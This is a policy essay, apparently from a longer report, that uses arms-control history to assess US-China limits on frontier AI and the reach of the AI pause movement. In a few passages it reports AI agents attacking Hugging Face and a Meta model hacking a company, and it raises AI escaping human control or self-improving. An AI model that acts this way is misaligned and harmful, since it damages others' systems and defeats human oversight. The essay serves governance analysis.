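| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The spread of nuclear weapons to new countries | Inspections of civilian nuclear sites | Still in force, though North Korea left |
| SALT I, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites | Later treaties went further |
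| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | No inspections | Still in force, though the Soviet Union broke it |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspections until 2001, then intelligence | The United States left in 2019 |
| New START, 2010 | Deployed long-range nuclear weapons | Inspections until 2020, data exchanges until 2023 | Expired in February 2026 |

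### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships they could hardly afford. Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, proposed that they stop building them for ten years, scrap those under construction and fix their fleets in the ratio 10:10:6, according to 1914-1918-online. The *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922), in The World and Japan Database, set the final limits at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy.

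Japan had two good reasons to accept a smaller fleet. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Japanese moderates feared the cost of a naval race, and that the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the treaty would shrink the American fleet too. But Japan's navy wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage, because its planners believed an attacking fleet had to be one and a half times as large as the defender's to win. The American fleet would have been 1.43 times the size of Japan's at 70 percent, but it was 1.67 times the size at the treaty's 60 percent.

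To make up for the difference, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed not to strengthen their fortifications in much of the Pacific, which made it hard for the Americans to fight near Japan. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that Hughes agreed to this because Congress would not have paid for large bases in Guam and the Philippines anyway. The closest equivalent for AI would be for Washington to loosen its chip controls in return for China accepting a limit that kept it behind. That bargain would be harder to strike, because Washington values those controls far more than Hughes valued unbuilt bases.

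The treaty needed no inspectors because battleships were huge and took years to build, usually in open yards. Britain's Admiralty expected to hear of a new one "from one source or another". The powers could not limit aircraft this way, since factories that made civilian planes could soon make bombers. Inspections might have helped, but Britain opposed them in the early 1930s because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen. France might then have stopped trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

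Competition moved to ships whose numbers the treaty did not limit. It allowed warships other than battleships and carriers to carry guns of up to 8 inches (HistoryCentral), and navies built cruisers up to the permitted size. The powers took eight years to limit these ships too. The London treaty of 1930 covered cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and extended the halt on new battleships to 1936 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). AI developers facing a limit on training would turn to better algorithms and running models for longer, and they would need much less than eight years to do so.

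Japan left because its politics changed. Many naval officers hated the London treaty, and a nationalist shot the prime minister who had accepted it. The army seized Manchuria in 1931, and naval officers murdered another prime minister in 1932. Japan then demanded a fleet as large as the American one, and in December 1934 it gave the two years' notice that the treaty required. Good verification could not have prevented this, because Japan left openly, but the notice period gave the others time to prepare. Finke proposes four months' notice for AI, which is shorter than the notice required in about seven in ten of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study.

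### What made missile limits acceptable

The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but signed SALT I eight years later. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the change. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, reply that American satellites could already find the main Soviet launch sites in 1962. But the Soviets used the same boosters and launch facilities for missiles and spacecraft, so Washington demanded inspections, which Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. A 1971 American intelligence estimate attributed the improvement in monitoring to these visible differences. Better satellites surely helped too, but they would have been of little use if the two kinds of rocket had still looked alike.

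The politics had also changed. The two arsenals were roughly equal by then, and both governments remembered the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Finke notes Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war during that crisis at one in three or higher. Neither condition clearly holds for AI. China has far less computing power than the United States, and no AI accident has yet frightened leaders as badly as the missile crisis did.

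Washington and Moscow made smaller agreements before they agreed to limit missiles. They set up a hotline in 1963, then improved it and signed an agreement on accidental war in September 1971, eight months before SALT I. This order is encouraging for people who hope the new US-China incident channel will lead to limits, but it is weak evidence that the small steps caused the large one, because the two governments could have taken them without ever limiting a missile.

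SALT I also left a gap because it limited launchers but not warheads. Both sides put several warheads on each missile, and their arsenals kept growing.

The shorter-range missiles that the INF Treaty later banned moved on trucks, so satellites could not monitor them. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them itself. The final treaty allowed continuous monitoring of only one production site on each side. At the Soviet site, a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was banned without revealing the design of the permitted ones. That sensor is the best precedent for AI monitoring equipment that reveals only whether a data centre is breaking a limit.

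Jervis credits change inside the Soviet Union more than clever techniques. Coe and Vaynman's account partly supports him, since Soviet political leaders had to decide that their generals' objections to inspection were exaggerated. Vaynman argues more generally in a new book, the subject of CSIS's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), that domestic upheaval can create an opening for arms control. Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms are an example, but Japan in the 1930s shows that upheaval can also destroy an agreement.

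In 2014, Washington publicly accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty, but it did not leave the treaty until 2019. The delay fits the National Institute for Public Policy's complaint about tolerated violations. Washington could wait five years because a few more Russian cruise missiles were not decisive. In Gan's example, a violation of an AI pause needs a response within about seven months.

### A ban without inspection

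The Biological Weapons Convention banned germ weapons completely but gave nobody the right to inspect. A country could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already given up its own programme in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little use for germ weapons.

The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its own biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme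 had existed.

Tens of thousands of people worked on the Soviet biological weapons programme, yet it stayed largely secret for about 15 years. That seriously weakens the case for expecting whistleblowers to expose a secret AI project within months. The comparison is inexact because the Soviet Union controlled travel and communications more tightly than China does today, and a fermenter is easier to hide than a data centre because it uses far less electricity. Still, the programme shows that a great power may sign a ban and break it from the start, even after its rival has disarmed.

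### The bombs that South Korea and Japan did not build

Trump said at the November summit that "Once you have the nuclear weapons, it's very hard not to have them," according to Kang. South Korea and Japan stopped before acquiring nuclear weapons, and American policy was a major reason.

South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops. It arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. The United States threatened to block support for South Korea's civilian reactors and warned that the alliance was at risk. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and dropped the French plant the next year. Interest in a bomb revived when President Carter planned to withdraw more troops, so American pressure worked best when the United States also kept protecting South Korea.

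Japan considered building a nuclear bomb after China tested one in 1964. Its prime minister, Eisaku Satō, asked for and received an American promise of protection in 1965. Officials later commissioned a secret study, which concluded that Japan could build a bomb but would alarm its neighbours and lose more than it gained. Public memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki also made a bomb politically dangerous.

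Both countries let international inspectors into their nuclear plants. Vaynman and Volpe think states could accept this because inspecting a civilian reactor reveals little about a country's armed forces. West German officials worried about industrial espionage when they negotiated the rules, but also saw that inspections would reassure Moscow. A data centre is more sensitive because the same one may serve an army, a bank and a chatbot.

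Japan and South Korea kept the ability to build nuclear weapons, and their restraint lasts only while both governments believe the American promise to defend them. Japan keeps about 8 tonnes of separated plutonium at home, enough for about a thousand bombs by the inspectors' standard of 8 kilograms each. In recent polls, roughly seven in ten South Koreans wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons.

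The United States could offer a similar bargain on AI. Japan and South Korea might give up training frontier models in return for guaranteed access to American ones and help defending against AI attacks. This could keep allies out of a race, but it would not restrain China, which would not accept American protection and has no larger ally to protect it.

### New START and the smaller power

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed launchers each, according to the Quincy Institute. Inspections stopped during the Covid pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement. Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026) notes that the Trump administration wants China to take part in whatever replaces it.

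China refuses to accept limits until the United States and Russia have made substantial cuts. Kang reports that China has more than 600 warheads, while the other two have more than 5,000 each. Limits at current levels would therefore hold China to about 12 percent of the American total, and Japan resented being held to 60 percent. At Japan's ratio, China's 600 warheads would correspond to an American arsenal of 1,000.

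China's position on nuclear weapons suggests which AI limits it would find hardest to accept. China has only about 6 percent as much AI computing power as the United States, so it would object to a freeze on each country's stock of chips even more than to a nuclear freeze. It might also refuse a limit on the capability of models, but that would be easier to accept because the gap in capability is much smaller and China would be giving up much less.

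### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Vaynman and Volpe sort 24 military technologies by whether outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and by how widely armies and businesses use them. Limits are hardest when the uses look alike and the technology is widely used, because states then need intrusive inspections that would also expose many other secrets. They call this combination the "dead zone". They place drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology in it, and expect AI to join them.

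This argument is convincing for military AI, since an inspector could not easily tell a targeting program from a commercial one. It is weaker against a limit on all large training runs, civilian or military, because inspectors would not have to know what a model was for. They would still have to distinguish training from ordinary use.

**Civilian value.** A limit that applies to AI models whatever their purpose is easier to check but does more economic harm. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have made armies easier to limit by banning all motor vehicles, but they would have lost civilian cars and lorries too. Battleships had no civilian use, so giving them up saved money. Halting frontier AI development would be more like banning motor vehicles, although people could keep using existing models.

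Private companies develop most frontier AI, whereas governments were the only customers for battleships and missiles. A government could end a naval race by cancelling its orders. To stop an AI company with its own investors and customers, the government would have to pass a law and enforce it. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 shows that this is possible, since it allows inspections of private chemical plants. But the chemical industry pressed for limits on those inspections to protect its trade secrets, and AI companies would surely do the same.

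A battleship took years to build, while developers can train a frontier model in months. New technology can also make a limit impossible to check. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without inspections, because American intelligence could then tell a weapon from a scientific satellite. Ten years later, a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also wreck one. The Soviets wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. This history is a strong argument for limiting frontier AI soon, while training still needs large data centres.

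Software is also easy to copy. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could watch the other side destroy its missiles. Watching a developer delete a model wouldn't prove that the model was gone, because another copy could be on a few hard drives in a safe. An AI agreement can therefore prevent new models much more reliably than it can remove existing ones.

AI also poses different dangers from nuclear weapons. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, extra warheads added little, so limiting them did little to weaken either side's security. Extra AI capability might still bring a large advantage. But an advanced AI model, unlike a missile in its silo, might improve itself or escape without either rival choosing to use it, so both may have more reason to fear it. Finke assumes that governments will come to see the danger of AI as comparable to that of nuclear war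 in the 1960s, but Trump and Xi do not yet act as if they believe this.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do with AI instead of what AI they possess. Governments could forbid AI attacks on hospitals or power grids, for example, without having to inspect data centres. However, they could respond to a violation only after the damage was done. That may be tolerable for a cyberattack, but it would be too late if the AI had already escaped human control.

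## How far one movement can change what states do

Neither the US nor the Chinese government plans to slow AI development, so some people outside government are trying to change that. A movement to slow or pause AI has grown since 2023, mainly in North America and Western Europe. It has very few members in China, Russia, Japan or South Korea, so the US government is the only one of the five it can pressure directly.

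### Members, money and reach

Three non-profits do much of the campaigning. PauseAI organises protests and volunteer groups, and wants a binding treaty to pause advanced general-purpose AI. ControlAI briefs legislators and asks them to prohibit superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute publishes open letters. Its 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence gathered more than 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

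PauseAI has very little money. It had groups in more than 15 countries but had spent less than $600,000 since 2023, according to da Rui and Fournes' *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. Fournes runs PauseAI and was asking for donations, but the size of its protests makes the spending figure believable. About 90 people attended a Berlin rally on 1 November 2026, according to PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026). Two weeks later a separate group, Stop The AI Race, brought about 150 people to OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco to demand a US-China treaty, according to Enikos' *«Stop The AI Race»*.

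The largest donors want regulation rather than a pause. Public First, a political fund backed by Anthropic and other supporters of AI safety, spent more than $63 million on the November 2026 American elections, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. That is over a hundred times what PauseAI had spent in three years. The movement also has allies who are less concerned about extinction. *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that faith groups, conservative commentators and trade unions drew up shared principles in March 2026. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* lists the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, among its supporters.

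Employees of AI companies joined in on 28 July 2026 with a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". On the first day 1,134 people signed, 267 of them anonymously, according to akrolsmir's (2026) copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the signers wanted Washington to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not call for an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as meant for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary.

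The statement was partly a warning from staff and partly lobbying by their employers. Dario Amodei signed it, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees have also acted against their bosses' wishes, in one case with a more measurable effect than most street protests have had. After many of his staff objected, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future, a fund that opposes strict AI rules.

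The movement has very little presence outside the West. PauseAI has no organised presence in Asia, and da Rui and Fournes say that new chapters there depend on raising more money. ControlAI's mailing list has more than 200,000 people, about a quarter in Britain and the rest in the United States, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. In its *2025 Impact report*, ControlAI promises a presence in every G7 country, which would include Japan, but the lawmakers it has briefed are in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany. The Future of Life Institute's staff work in the United States and Europe, and the companies whose employees signed "Pacing the Frontier" are all American. None of these groups describes any work in Russia. Small local groups may well exist in Tokyo or Seoul, but the main campaigns could not mobilise many voters there.

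The movement has some supporters in China, most of them scientists. A few scientists whom officials trust may influence the government more than thousands of protesters would. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that Yi Zeng, who directs an AI ethics centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed a 2023 call to pause giant AI experiments and a statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

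### Three routes to foreign policy

Campaigners can try to change foreign policy through voters and legislators, who press their own government. They can also work through experts who persuade officials, often in private, or through networks that press a government from abroad. The political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink called pressure from abroad a "boomerang", because people whose own government ignores them ask foreign allies to press it.

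| Country | Voters and legislators | Experts | Pressure from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Open | Open | Weak |
| China | Closed | Open to scientists whom the state trusts | Weak, and Beijing suspects containment |
| Russia | Closed | Narrow | Weak from the West, possibly stronger from China |
| Japan | Open but little used | Open | Strong from the United States |
| South Korea | Open but little used | Open | Strong from the United States |

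South Korea may be the movement's biggest missed opportunity. Mass protests there helped remove a president in 2017, and citizens and legislators stopped another from imposing martial law in December 2024. A Korean campaign could at least demand real penalties for breaking the AI Basic Act's rules on large training runs. In Russia, by contrast, people can go to prison for working with a foreign group the state has labelled "undesirable".

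### Voters, from the nuclear freeze to the 2026 midterms

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze is the closest precedent for a popular movement against an arms race. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people marched in New York in June 1982, and that autumn a freeze won in nine of the ten states that voted on it. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected a freeze. President Reagan opposed it and won 49 states in the 1984 election. The United States also deployed new missiles in Europe despite huge protests there.

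The campaign therefore failed to get a freeze, and historians disagree about what it achieved. Lawrence Wittner credits the protests with pushing Reagan towards arms talks and softer language. In April 1982, as the campaign grew, Reagan said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", which Trump, Xi and Putin repeated in November 2026. Jeffrey Knopf, a political scientist, also finds that protest helped get American governments to negotiate. Beth Fischer gives more weight to Reagan's own fear of nuclear war, which grew after a NATO exercise in 1983 that some Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparations for an attack. Reagan's admirers credit his military build-up, and others credit Gorbachev.

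The protests probably made talks start sooner and changed what Reagan said in public. They cannot explain why the Soviet Union accepted inspections in 1987, because Soviet citizens who tried to form an independent peace group in 1982 faced arrest and, in one case, a psychiatric hospital. The freeze campaign needed a change in Moscow that it could not bring about, and the AI movement likewise needs a change in Beijing that it cannot bring about.

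In an exit poll cited by NDTV Profit, two-thirds of American voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates whom Public First supported won their seats, compared with 41 of the 48 whom Leading the Future supported. Those rates are a poor measure of either fund's influence, because Leading the Future chose many candidates in safe seats. Some winners also disappointed Leading the Future. Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, endorsed state AI rules after the fund had spent more than $2 million on him.

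Michael Kleinman, who heads the Future of Life Institute's US policy work, said after the vote that "the pro-human movement is winning". The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85* gives a more cautious assessment, citing a poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more said the same of the cost of living, corruption, immigration enforcement or the war with Iran.

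The clearest results came from local votes on data centres. Voters chose restrictions or rejected new projects in 44 of the 45 votes that officials had finished counting. But the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. The freeze ballots of 1982 put the arms race itself to voters, while many people who opposed a data centre in 2026 were worried about noise and electricity bills.

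*Tech backlash and diplomacy*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, suggests that after the election lawmakers could still attach conditions to federal money or the defence budget to make the White House negotiate red lines with China. It also predicts that the new committee chairs will tighten controls on chips for China. The election could therefore increase American pressure for talks while reducing China's interest in them.

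Support for an actual pause is much narrower. VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety names Abdul El-Sayed, senator-elect for Michigan, as another supporter of stronger measures. Any federal law would need 60 votes in the Senate and would then have to survive a presidential veto.

### Scientists who meet across borders

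In 1955 Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to warn jointly about nuclear weapons. The meetings that followed took their name from Pugwash, the Canadian village that hosted the first one in 1957. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels compares the Pugwash meetings with today's meetings of Chinese and Western AI scientists.

Pugwash's admirers credit it with preparing the way for several treaties. The strongest example is the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the American argument that such defences would speed up the arms race, but five years later his government accepted limits on them. Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that contacts between scientists helped to change Soviet minds. Sceptics reply that the defences were expensive and worked badly, which was reason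 enough to limit them. The Soviet state also chose which of its scientists could attend Pugwash meetings, so Western officials suspected propaganda.

Scientists could not settle disputes that their governments wanted to keep open. In 1962 members of Pugwash proposed sealed, automatic stations to detect underground nuclear tests. Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many inspections should accompany them, and the test ban of 1963 left underground tests legal. Scientists had more success in 1986, when the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American non-profit, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences installed seismometers near the main Soviet test site before the two governments had agreed on any such monitoring. Private researchers could do the same for AI by testing monitoring equipment at one Chinese and one American data centre.

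Meetings of this kind are now common in AI. Track 2 dialogues bring together scientists, former officials and other private citizens from rival countries. Track 1.5 talks also include serving officials, who take part in a private capacity. Chinese and Western groups have held about a dozen such meetings since 2023, according to *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026).

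The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the best known. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin started them in Oxford in 2023. In Beijing in 2024 the participants agreed on red lines, including that no AI should copy or improve itself without human approval. This red line covers much of what Amodei now fears from recursive self-improvement. The fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, dealt with AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. Participants urged states to recognise both as a common threat, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*. They warned that within a year groups with little technical skill might be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states can manage now, as Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reports.

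China's AI safety body is the best evidence that experts can influence Beijing. A small group of Chinese scientists began to raise concerns in the late 2010s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Senior Chinese figures then attended the 2023 Bletchley summit and signed the statement on extinction risk, which made AI safety a respectable policy subject. The China AI Safety and Development Association followed in 2025, with Yao and Yi Zeng among its leaders. Beijing had other aims too, as the word "development" in the association's name shows. The effect on companies has been modest, since Thorbecke reports that only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results with any release over the past year.

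More technical meetings may not help much. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, argues that experts have already discussed many of the technical questions and that the main obstacle is now political. It wants the US and Chinese governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions before official talks. In November, Washington tightened its chip rules three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

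The East Asia Quadrilateral Dialogue includes legislators as well as scientists. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American non-profit, runs it with partners in Japan and South Korea. Kulacki's *Great Power Competition is a Dead End* (2023) reports that more than 33 people from the United States, China, Japan and South Korea attended the first meeting in Tokyo, including six Japanese and Korean legislators. Legislators can take ideas straight into parliament, so the dialogue has two of the three routes in Japan and South Korea. Kulacki says the 2025 meeting produced dozens of proposals, some of them on AI. But the public text, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Joint Statement on 2025 East Asia Quadrilateral Dialogue* (2025), does not mention AI, and no government is known to have adopted any of the proposals.

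Russia takes no part in the Quadrilateral Dialogue, but it belongs to the Northeast Asia Cooperation Dialogue, a Track 1.5 forum founded in 1993. The UC Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (2026), which runs the forum, lists all five countries and North Korea as members and calls it the precedent for the Six-Party Talks on North Korea's nuclear programme. Those talks ran from 2003 to 2009, and North Korea tested its first bomb during them. Still, *Northeast Asia Rivals Come Together to Discuss Geopolitical Fault Lines* (Ryan, 2024) reports that officers and officials from all five countries met in Tokyo in May 2024, while Russia was at war in Ukraine. A session on AI-equipped drones at the forum would take very little to arrange.

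### Landmines, the nuclear ban and pressure from abroad

Campaigners have persuaded much of the world to ban landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons over the objections of great powers. A coalition of non-profits began working against landmines in 1992. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate outside the UN's consensus talks, and they finished a treaty in 1997. Similar coalitions helped bring about two later bans. More than 100 countries adopted the 2008 ban on cluster munitions without the United States, China or Russia, and 122 voted to adopt the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

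| Treaty | United States | China | Russia | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine ban, 1997 | Outside | Outside | Outside | Joined in 1998 | Outside |
| Nuclear weapons ban, 2017 | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |

Japan, which had little need for mines on its own territory, joined the landmine ban after its foreign minister, Keizō Obuchi, overruled reluctant officials. South Korea, which faces a large army across a land border, stayed out. The United States also stayed out after other governments refused to exempt its mines in Korea. Japan and South Korea have both stayed out of the treaty banning nuclear weapons because they rely on American ones for protection. Japan has done so despite the memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

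The landmine ban influenced some countries that never signed it. Legal trade in mines almost disappeared, and for some years the United States limited its use of them to the Korean Peninsula. But the effect was weakest where people felt most threatened. The United States sent mines to Ukraine in 2024, and the next year Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced they would leave the treaty because of Russia.

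If AI follows this pattern, a ban on superintelligence would attract countries that cannot build it. Japan might join, since its plans centre on robots and modest models. Joining would be harder for South Korea, which hopes to match the world's best models. The United States and China would probably stay out as long as each thought the other might build superintelligence first. The landmine treaty saved many lives without them because mines kill people mainly in the countries that use them. But a superintelligence that escaped control in California would also endanger the countries that had joined the ban.

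Pressure from abroad also works poorly when nobody inside the target country asks for it. The state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China, according to Thorbecke. A Chinese campaign group that asked foreigners for help would confirm that suspicion, and the authorities would probably shut the group down.

### Campaigns or incidents

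It is hard to tell whether campaigners or the incidents of 2026 caused the recent changes, but any change made before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 must have had a cause other than that attack.

| Change | Date | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit on AI safety | 2023 | ChatGPT's success and warnings from experts |
| California and New York laws on frontier AI | Late 2025 | Sympathetic legislators and campaign groups |
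| More than 110 British lawmakers call superintelligence a security threat | By January 2026 | ControlAI's briefings |
| US-China agreement to hold AI talks | May 2026 | The two governments' own concerns |
| 22-country declaration on human control | September 2026 | Mainly the Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI's pause in training | September 2026 | A security failure at OpenAI |

The movement's clearest successes came before July, and they were modest. The two state laws mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and neither limits training. In Britain, personal meetings won over more parliamentarians than emails did. ControlAI's subscribers there sent more than 10,000 emails, which persuaded only five to ten parliamentarians. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, now leads the group's British campaign, according to *Should AI be formally recognized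 as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026). An amendment that named superintelligence as a national security threat attracted press attention, but it was only a proposal.

In the *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea (2026) also credits the group with a series of hearings in the Canadian parliament. This is ControlAI's own claim, though its staff did testify.

The larger changes came after the attack. The UN's scientific panel cited the attack in its September warning, Aguirre notes, and the 22-country declaration came the same day. In Washington, even Brad Carson, the head of Public First, links the growing number of AI bills to worries about powerful models such as Mythos and Claude Fable, according to an article on Rep. Lieu's website. The statement "Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week after OpenAI's role became public, Hajdari reports. The attack cannot fully explain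 the statement, because Anthropic had already said in June that slowing down would probably be good.

Campaigners tried to use the incidents. In August, WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026) opened with the news that an AI model from Meta had hacked a company, and asked the European Union to lead efforts towards a temporary pause. But the incidents do not seem to have drawn many more people to protests. More than 300 marched in London in February, and Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* puts the November march at "hundreds". So far the attack has moved officials and AI researchers much more than the public.

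Da Rui and Fournes argue that a movement must exist before a crisis, because the chance to use the crisis passes quickly. The events of 2026 partly support this. Ministers who wanted to respond in September already had demands and draft treaties to choose from, and they chose the mildest option, a non-binding declaration. A larger movement might have pushed them further, though no country has yet tested that.

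### Pressure in one country

A movement that is strong only in the West could slow the West and leave China free to catch up. PauseAI lists this among its own possible failures as "West pauses, China wins", and therefore asks for a treaty instead of a pause by one country. But campaigners cannot choose which of their demands a government accepts. A domestic limit could easily come first, because a legislature can pass one by itself, while a treaty needs China's consent.

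Companies can also build elsewhere. The Center for AI Safety expects blocked data centres to reappear in other American states, or in other countries if the United States banned them nationally. The Cato Institute notes that Google announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia around the time of the midterms, though nothing shows that the votes caused it. If local bans stopped ten data centres and companies built eight of them abroad, the world would have only two fewer, and foreign governments would decide who could inspect the eight that were built.

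Supporters reply that somebody has to make the first offer, and a movement in one country can persuade its government to do so. That country could be a middle power. Canadian members of parliament and senators want their country to negotiate a verified ban on superintelligence, according to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*, and PauseAI's German branch wants the German government to start talks with the rest of the EU and Britain. Canada led the negotiations to ban landmines. But Canada would give up little by offering to ban superintelligence, so China would learn nothing about American intentions from the offer.

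First moves by great powers have had mixed results. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and within two months the United States and the Soviet Union had signed the partial test ban. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped all Soviet tests. Reagan's government kept testing, and after 18 months the Soviet Union resumed its own tests.

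An offer is persuasive only if a government that intended to race would be unlikely to make it. In the stag hunt described at the start, China should restrain itself only if it thinks the chance of American restraint is at least two-thirds. Suppose China first puts that chance at 50 percent. If an American government that intended restraint would pass a certain law 60 percent of the time, and one that intended to race would pass it 20 percent of the time, the law raises China's estimate to 75 percent. If a government that intended to race would pass it 50 percent of the time, the estimate rises only to about 55 percent, which is still below two-thirds. In the prisoner's dilemma no offer would work, because China would gain by racing whatever it believed about American intentions.

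The United States could make a convincing offer without risking its whole lead. Congress could require every developer to wait 90 days before using a new frontier model for AI research, as Amodei has proposed. The rule would lapse after a year unless China adopted it too. By the earlier estimates, two waits a year would shorten the American lead of six to eight months by one month if the new models made researchers 20 percent faster, or by three months if they made them twice as fast. Trump could veto the law, and its supporters are far short of the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override him.
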